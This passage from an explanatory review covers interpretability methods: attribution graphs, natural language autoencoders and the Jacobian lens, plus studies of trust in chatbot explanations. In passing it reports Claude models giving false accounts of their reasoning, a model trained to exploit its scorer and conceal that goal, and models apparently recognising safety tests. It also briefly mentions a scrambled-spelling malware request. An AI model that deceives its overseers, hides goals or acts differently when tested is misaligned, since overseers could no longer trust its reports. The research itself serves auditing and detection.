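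Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which of three dates was the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right date, because that happened in the attention. A year later, *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on free software for building such graphs, still lists frozen attention and the high cost of training transcoders as limitations.

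Other groups have adopted the method despite these problems. Neuronpedia reports replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], and puts the copy through a demanding test, replacing all 32 MLPs at once without correcting any errors and comparing the resulting pictures with the originals on 512 prompts.

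### Texas before Austin

When a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it may have worked out the state first, or it may have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to find out which Haiku does.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated a group of features that promote the names of capitals. This group and the Texas group together activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

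The researchers fixed the labels and groups, then tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, so this is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention, which suggests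 that those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

In the Dallas case, the model used the two-step route and the direct link side by side, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they examined. A chatbot may therefore have stored ibuprofen and lisinopril as a pair and also apply a rule about the two classes of drug.

In a medical case close to the woman's question, the researchers described a patient 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and a blood pressure of 162/98, and asked Haiku which one other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the condition wasn't named in the prompt. The pregnancy and the blood pressure contributed most to activating them. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested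 decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder disorders it had represented more weakly as an alternative.

Such a graph for the ibuprofen advice could show whether the warning depended on information about the kidneys, the father's age or an instruction in the prompt, but it could also be inconclusive. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. They caution that the case studies don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

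### Adding 36 and 59

People usually learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Haiku gets the right answer, 95, by a different method. One path in its graph estimates the size of the sum, with features for "roughly 36" and "roughly 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". A parallel path deals only with the last digits, and in it a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

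Ameisen and colleagues checked that the two paths were largely separate. Suppressing the features for the last digits disrupted that path and left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the reverse was also true. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the feature for the 9 produced 91, though by the same logic the answer should have been 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

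Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku in a conversation how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They drew the graph for the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features for rough size and last digits as before.

The reply gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, but as far as the graph and the experiments show, it is not how the model arrived at 95. The difference between justifying an answer and explaining how it was produced is clearer here than in the tests with planted cues, because nobody had tried to mislead Haiku, the sum was trivial, and there was no evident reason for the reply to conceal the method.

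Outsiders could hardly have discovered from the model's answers that its explanation was false, since both methods give 95. The two methods might even produce the same mistake, because someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so would a model that combined the right last digit with too low an estimate. The false explanation would also help people predict the model's answers, since it would lead them to expect correct sums, and Haiku usually gets small sums right.

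According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by whatever method training produces. Their evidence shows that the description and the method differ. Their explanation of why is plausible, but it is a conjecture because they didn't trace how the model produced the words about carrying.

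The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Since the mechanism reappears in such a different task, it is unlikely to be specific to one prompt.

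### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the cases they published are successes and a biased sample, and that even in these cases they uncovered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves whether an insight was satisfying, so the figure is only a rough guide to what others would find.

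Analyzing a graph is also slow. A trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, and follow-up experiments take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly reports a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single token, so at one to two hours per graph, analyzing every token of a 200-token answer would take 200 to 400 hours.

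A single well-chosen token can stand for a larger decision. To study refusals in the model Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "I", because Haiku's refusals begin with "I apologize". A single token can also reveal a plan. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, it ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they injected a planned word, and the model ended the line with it 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and a patronising tone is harder to locate than a rhyme.

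The transcoder for Haiku reconstructed the original activations with an average error of 21.7 per cent. The errors tend to be largest on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which people often use when they try to get round a model's safeguards. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

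By default the graphs show only active features, but an output can also depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in conversations and are suppressed when the model recognises a famous name. If the model recognises a researcher's name but has not learned which papers he wrote, these features can still be suppressed, and the model then makes up an answer. To explain this kind of error, someone has to guess which inactive feature to look for.

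Features may also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Researchers deal with this by grouping features under one label, so the simplified diagrams depend on their judgement about which features belong together.

### Several circuits for one task

Even a well-tested circuit may be one of several that would pass the same tests. Méloux and co-authors (2025) used simple models and tasks to examine formally whether a fixed behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

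In their main task, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to". It succeeds if it gives "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom". The researchers looked for a small set of connections between the model's components that could do this with every other connection switched off. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

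This gave the researchers two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, each less than 4 per cent of the total. Both selected the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those in either circuit. As the researchers continued to 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit of only three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three, the search still found another good circuit.

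Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is a real part of the model's workings, but only one of many valid realisations, and that researchers shouldn't present it as *the* mechanism. This is reasonable, although their results don't settle how the intact model does the task. When they switched off the first circuit and left everything else on, the model chose the right name 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, even though more than 90 per cent of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the few connections the circuits share are disproportionately important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. A circuit's ability to do a task alone is therefore weaker evidence of how the model normally works than one might expect.

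Attribution graphs don't come from a search for the smallest sufficient circuit, so these results don't apply to them directly. But they have a related problem, because a different transcoder would produce different features. Hu and colleagues report that individual features may be unstable across independently trained autoencoders, while the broader directions they cover are reproducible. They also cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. The claim that Haiku represents the state before it names the capital may therefore be more secure than any claim about which features represent it.

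### Standards for mechanistic claims

Ameisen and colleagues suggest judging an account by whether people can understand its parts, whether the parts are enough to produce the behaviour, and whether the original model uses them. These criteria can conflict. Pruning a graph makes it easier to read but less complete, and a circuit that is sufficient in isolation may not be the one the model uses.

Each group has chosen its own tests, so results are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions of evaluation and a protocol that combines them. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and cite other researchers who want the field's claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

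Hu and colleagues focus more on what researchers can infer from a result. They start from the principle that every finding depends on how it was measured. They argue that researchers should also treat their choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis, because a method designed to find features will find them even if the model's computation is organised in some other way. Besides showing that the model uses a piece of information and what role a component has, researchers should establish how the components depend on one another and what stays the same under other conditions.

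An experiment on mice shows how researchers can establish dependence. During the delay before a planned movement, neural activity on both sides of a region at the front of the mouse's brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't return before the delay ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the experimenters couldn't have learned by silencing only one side.

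The explanation of addition meets these standards fairly well. Interventions changed the answer, swapping one last-digit feature for another changed a date as expected, the two paths were largely independent, and the smaller test model showed the same structure. The explanation of the multiple-choice question fails early because the graph omits the step that mattered. Readers would learn more from a report of which standards each claim meets than from a general statement that researchers have "explained" a behaviour.

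### Automating the explanation

If experts need hours for each prompt, they can't cover the number of models and questions unless software does part of the work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can explain circuits that others have already located.

Testing this requires circuits whose components have known functions. Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained to resemble ordinary networks. One transformer calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", using one component to mark each "x" and another to average the marks. The 84 circuits contain 163 components in all.

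The HyVE system takes a circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it records the activity, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal by intervening. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again. Finally, it describes each component and infers what the whole circuit does.

With the best language model for each measure, HyVE chose the correct role label from five options for 79 per cent of components and correctly described 83 per cent of the tasks. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 44 per cent of components. For written descriptions of the components, the best average score was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two language models graded each description and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed substantially with those of human judges. HyVE therefore often identified what a circuit was for without correctly describing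 how its parts achieved it.

The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but failed when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code didn't run or they left questions unresolved. This is a serious weakness, since language models often produce plausible explanations, and a hypothesis about a mechanism is no more than that until it is tested. The circuits were also tiny, averaging about two components. On a more realistic circuit, which adds three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B, HyVE explained eight of ten components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, it explained six correctly and three partly.

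### What an ordinary user gets from it

The woman who asked about ibuprofen can't read an attribution graph, and she couldn't obtain one, because drawing it requires access to the model's activations. If the company gave her a simplified diagram, she couldn't check its labels. Even if real understanding requires knowing the mechanism, a mechanistic account doesn't give her that understanding.

Other people can use the account on her behalf, just as patients benefit from toxicology reports they never read. Engineers could use it to examine a sample of conversations about painkillers and check whether the model's warnings depend on the drugs or on any mention of an elderly parent. Running the model repeatedly takes less work for cases they can test directly, but the internal account is more useful for judging cases they haven't tried, such as newly approved drugs. It may also help them identify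 which internal states to alter to change the behaviour.

Auditors can also use accounts of the mechanism to find out what a model's own statements may not reveal. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of doing whatever the software that scored its answers was known to overrate. That software favoured chocolate in recipes, for example, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, this Claude answered "Chocolate". Anthropic reports that the model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but that researchers could see features for these biases inside it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features were active in every conversation they examined, even when the biases had nothing to do with the topic.

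This arrangement requires her to trust people she will never meet. The company's engineers have an interest in a favourable result, and outside auditors can examine only what the company lets them see. The auditors also have to understand the limits of a favourable result. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

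## Translating internal states into plain language

An attribution graph can take an expert hours to interpret, and someone then has to explain the result to non-experts. Several research groups have tried to avoid this work by training language models, called activation verbalisers, to describe activations directly in ordinary sentences. These explanations are meant to be as readable as a chatbot's own reply but derived from the internal state behind the output.

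### Teaching a model to describe activations

The main obstacle is the lack of activations paired with correct descriptions to train on. Activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, are trained on cases where the answer is already known, for example because the prompt contained a certain instruction. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to label the features of a sparse autoencoder without seeing the passages in which they are active.

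Natural language autoencoders need no questions or known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced them and applied them to several of Anthropic's Claude models. The method takes one activation, *h*, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A copy of the same model, called the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a gap. The software inserts the activation into the gap, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes four or five short snippets of text.

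A second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It receives the description but not *h*, and produces a list of numbers, *ĥ*. Training minimizes the difference between *ĥ* and *h*, so the description has to contain enough information to rebuild *h*.

The reconstructor learns by regression, adjusting its parameters a little at a time to reduce the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The verbaliser outputs sampled words, which can't be adjusted in such small steps, so it learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller errors.

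None of this requires the text to be readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text degenerated while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They cut off passages at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there, and trained both copies on these summaries paired with the real activations. Opus was given only the passages, so its summaries were educated guesses about what the activations contained.

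During the main training, a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this starting point. The penalty grows as the verbaliser's next-token probabilities diverge from those it gave after the warm start. The warm start and the penalty make the descriptions readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Opus's summaries may also have introduced biases.

### What the score means

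The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing the mean, regardless of the description. If that error is 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

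A score of 0.7 means that the reconstructions capture 70 per cent of the variation among activations at one layer. It doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the statements in the descriptions are true, or that they give 70 per cent of the reasons for an output. A component of the activation may determine the answer but contribute very little to the variance, so omitting it from a description could barely lower the score.

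Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies were communicating in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or reordering their snippets lowered the score only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information.

Much of that text is false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims. This takes a lot of reading, since describing every token of a 200-token answer, at about 500 tokens per description, would produce around 100,000 tokens.

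### Edits and independent checks

Some of the best evidence for the method comes from a rhyming couplet that Lindsey and colleagues used to show that Haiku plans ahead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same first line, which ends in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

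They then edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the first result from the second and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. This steering made the model end the line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

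Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. Another experiment avoided this problem by using a prompt that included a formula rewarding even numbers. The user asked for a random odd number, and Opus nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became more common. A random change to the activation had less effect. However, the model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public service.

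In other cases, the researchers used different methods to confirm what the descriptions suggested. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with answers still in the original language. In another case, they rigged a calculator to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

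The researchers also tested the method on the version of Claude that had been secretly trained to exploit flaws in the software that scored it. An automated investigator with a verbaliser could identify this training as the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Because the researchers knew the right answer, this is a fairer test than checking whether a reading of an ordinary conversation seems plausible.

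*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence that a verbaliser adds information about the model's own state and doesn't merely reconstruct the prompt. The evidence comes from twelve models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers that had never been trained on these altered models named the word in 14 to 27 per cent of their descriptions. They may have guessed it from the hints in some cases, but they couldn't have copied it from the model's text if the model avoided saying the word, as it was trained to do.

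### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that a good reconstruction is not evidence of a good explanation.

1. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only text that identifies which activation it was.
2. Text can identify an activation and still misdescribe what it does.
3. Therefore the reconstruction score doesn't test whether the description explains the activation correctly.

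The claim about what the reconstructor needs follows from the training method, since the score only compares two lists of numbers. To show that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to locate the activation, the second can be false without lowering the score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

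The same could happen with the advice about ibuprofen. A description might read "an older man's painkillers; preparing a warning because of his kidneys". If changing the ending to "because of his age" gave an equally good reconstruction, the engineers would want to know which version was right, but the score would not help them decide.

In the rabbit experiment, editing the description changed what the model wrote, which seems to count against this argument. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words picked out a different state and that this state affected the output. But the evidence for this came from steering, a separate test on the model itself, rather than from the reconstruction score. They also question the conclusion that the reward experiment revealed a belief. The state could equally represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, and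 the same steering would have the same effect in each case.

The argument is sound as a point about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded most of it. They wrote that the training objective does not require the text to be related in meaning to the activation. They also warned that the verbaliser might draw inferences beyond what the activation contains, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given statement. They recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means. As Šekrst and Geld complain, Anthropic's announcement for general readers was less cautious and presented the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

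Their more serious criticism is that this advice fails where people most need the tool. Developers want to know, for example, whether a model recognises a safety test without saying so, since it might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that referred to being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model itself never mentioned a test. Such descriptions generally became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But nobody can observe what the model "believes", and Šekrst and Geld point out that the same change would occur if the internal state represented only artificial wording.

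Their own proposals suggest that the situation is less hopeless. They want reports to separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that describes its effects, and to mark the second part as a hypothesis until it passes a test. Engineers could edit the doubtful clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support. If it does, engineers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. They can run this test even when nobody knows the model's aims in advance, although it may not distinguish a belief from other states with similar effects.

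### How often the two come apart

The argument shows that a description could identify an activation and still be wrong about it, but not how often this happens. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured something close to this on a released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to choose between descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was a copy of the description with a single claim altered, such as "copyright" for "trademark", it chose the original 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

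The result is discouraging because the judge could compare each version with the real activation, which no human reader can do. But this interpretation assumes that the original descriptions were true. If the verbaliser had invented the claim in question, both versions were false, and a score near 50 per cent would be unsurprising. The altered claims also concerned only the content of the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would assess claims about the model's processing.

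In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested an autoencoder that describes the activations of the open model Qwen2.5-7B in words and reconstructs them from those descriptions. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, and the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive, and a related check often missed a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The quality of the reconstruction therefore seems to depend much more on the gist of a description than on its details.

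Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories, where the correct description was always known. In all five standard runs, the two copies developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbaliser could make little use of these codes. Denamganaï found no such codes in the released autoencoder, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in theirs, so the risk has so far been shown only in a small artificial setting.

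### Changing the reward or the model

One response is to reward the verbaliser differently. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the original training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente's group had reported a roughly constant rate for the Claude models. Lek and colleagues also tested four released autoencoders and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the claims. Yet a language model given only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can evidently be very informative as a whole even when most of its claims are unreliable.

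The verbaliser's reward may be part of the problem. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbaliser correctly describes it as horizontal. The reconstructor must still make a single guess, and the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The description therefore doesn't improve the reconstructor's expected score, so the verbaliser gets no credit for ruling out up and down.

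Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", knowing that the answer is horizontal now helps. The descriptions remained about as useful on average, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 for Gemma and from 81 to 73 for Apertus. Most claims still lacked support, however, and the new reward doesn't test what a state does either. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also tries to reduce invented details, using preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs.

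Dingeto instead changes the model under study. The method, RECAP, adds simple predictors during the model's training and rewards the model for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, a new verbaliser's reports of words from the context were correct 44 per cent of the time with RECAP and 6 per cent without it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, ranked the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones about 96 per cent of the time with RECAP and 82 per cent without it. An auditor could therefore check the verbaliser's text against the probe for the chosen facts.

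RECAP covers only facts that the developers choose in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training. It also shows what the model stores, but not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A company could use such a method to make "the patient takes lisinopril" easy to read and still not know whether that fact caused the warning.

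### Which states can be put into words

All these methods assume that words can express the state in question. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that some states are much better suited to this than others. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, which looks for states that the model is ready to talk about. For each layer *ℓ*, it calculates how a tiny change in an activation would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

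*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), over all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying an activation by *J*(*ℓ*), then scoring the vocabulary as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from the effects of one particular prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the model only counted, but the lists included "halfway" and "done" along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

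The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states made up of a few such word directions. They found that the model can report these states, maintain them when instructed, reason with them and use them in different tasks. At any time, the J-space contains only a small part of what the model represents. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it performed poorly at more complex internal reasoning.

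This pattern resembles global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, while the rest goes unnoticed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives the example of a reader who cannot observe how her brain adjusts her posture. The resemblance is mainly functional, since a language model has no clearly separate processors and none of the feedback loops that the theory assigns to the brain. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their questions partly shaped the paper, so their commentary is informed but not an independent replication.

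Gurnee's group also tested what the reportable states do. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding states could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before. This is the kind of intervention Šekrst and Geld ask for, and it suggests that these states affect how the model behaves in tests, but it doesn't establish that they amount to a belief about being tested.

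The lens's output is nearly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to one token, which may exclude a drug name such as "lisinopril". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) deals with terms that span several tokens by scoring how strongly an activation supports each candidate phrase.

If most of a model's features lie outside the J-space, an explanation limited to what the model is ready to say will usually be partial. It might correctly report that the model was representing kidneys and old age when it advised against ibuprofen, but omit the automatic processing that determined how strongly it worded the warning. Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 could have a similar cause if the features it used for addition lie outside this space. A natural language autoencoder may not have this limit, because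 its verbaliser trains on whole activations and might learn to describe states that the model would never mention. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure how far this extends, and note that a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other techniques can detect it.

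## What explanations do to trust and reliance

An explanation can be faithful and readable without changing what anybody does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness as a separate quality, which depends on whether the explanation helps people achieve their goal. The woman asking about ibuprofen wants to follow the chatbot's advice if it is right and ignore it if it is wrong. Experiments with users show that explanations often help with only one of these.

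### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, here the woman's willingness to depend on the chatbot. Reliance is what she does, such as buying paracetamol because the chatbot suggested it. Trustworthiness is a property of the chatbot. It depends largely on how often the chatbot's advice is right, and her opinion of the chatbot doesn't change it.

Someone might rely on a chatbot they distrust because the pharmacy is closed, or trust it and still ask the pharmacist out of habit. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) draws on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 account, in which beliefs about a machine shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, but any of these connections can fail. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people who trusted a fact-checking system more also followed it more often,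 but the correlation was 0.43, which means trust accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed it.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts it as overreliance on language models when people accept wrong answers or hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. Experiments mostly measure how often people accept wrong answers, because that is easier to count.

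More trust is an improvement only if it tracks correctness. Suppose explanations raise the share of a chatbot's answers that a user accepts from 60 to 90 per cent, and she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate both before and after. If 80 of 100 answers are right, her good decisions (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) rise from 56 to 74. If only 30 are right, they fall from 46 to 34. In both cases, she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A useful explanation would widen the gap between the share of right answers she accepts and the share of wrong answers she accepts.

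### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults in the United States difficult factual questions along with answers attributed to a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had collected Theta's responses in advance from ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity, both running OpenAI's GPT-4o, to control what each participant saw.

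They wrote 32 questions with two possible answers, based on books of surprising facts, and kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the correct answer is no). Each participant answered eight questions. Theta was right on four and wrong on four, and in each set of four, one answer came alone, one with a paragraph of explanation, one with three links to sources and one with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the internet themselves, and nobody told them how often Theta was wrong.

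The table gives the percentage of questions participants answered correctly. The last two columns, calculated from Kim's averages, estimate this percentage for a model that is right 50 or 90 per cent of the time.

| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong | Model right 50% | Model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
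| With sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| With both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent when Theta was right, but lowered it from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent when Theta was wrong. Since each question had only two answers, both changes mean that participants agreed with Theta more often when they saw an explanation. They also became more confident and asked for less further information. About two thirds or more wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer alone, compared with 28 per cent after an explanation, and it made little difference whether Theta was right.

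By contrast, participants who saw links to sources but no explanation accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5 per cent for those who had none. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, which could explain part of the difference. Some participants also treated missing links as a warning sign, although right and wrong answers were equally likely to lack them in this experiment.

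Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave its population as around 213 million and South America's as around 430 million. These figures contradict the answer, because they give Brazil about half of the total. Participants still agreed with Theta in 69.7 per cent of cases when the explanation for a wrong answer was inconsistent, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred by chance, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

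All these explanations were justifications, because the researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend. But in a preliminary study where 16 people used ChatGPT itself, nine took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it arrived at its answers.

### When an explanation is worth showing

Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of questions it gets right, Kim's averages give users an expected accuracy of

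with explanation: 78.2*p* + 17.2(1 − *p*)
answer alone: 67.2*p* + 21.8(1 − *p*)

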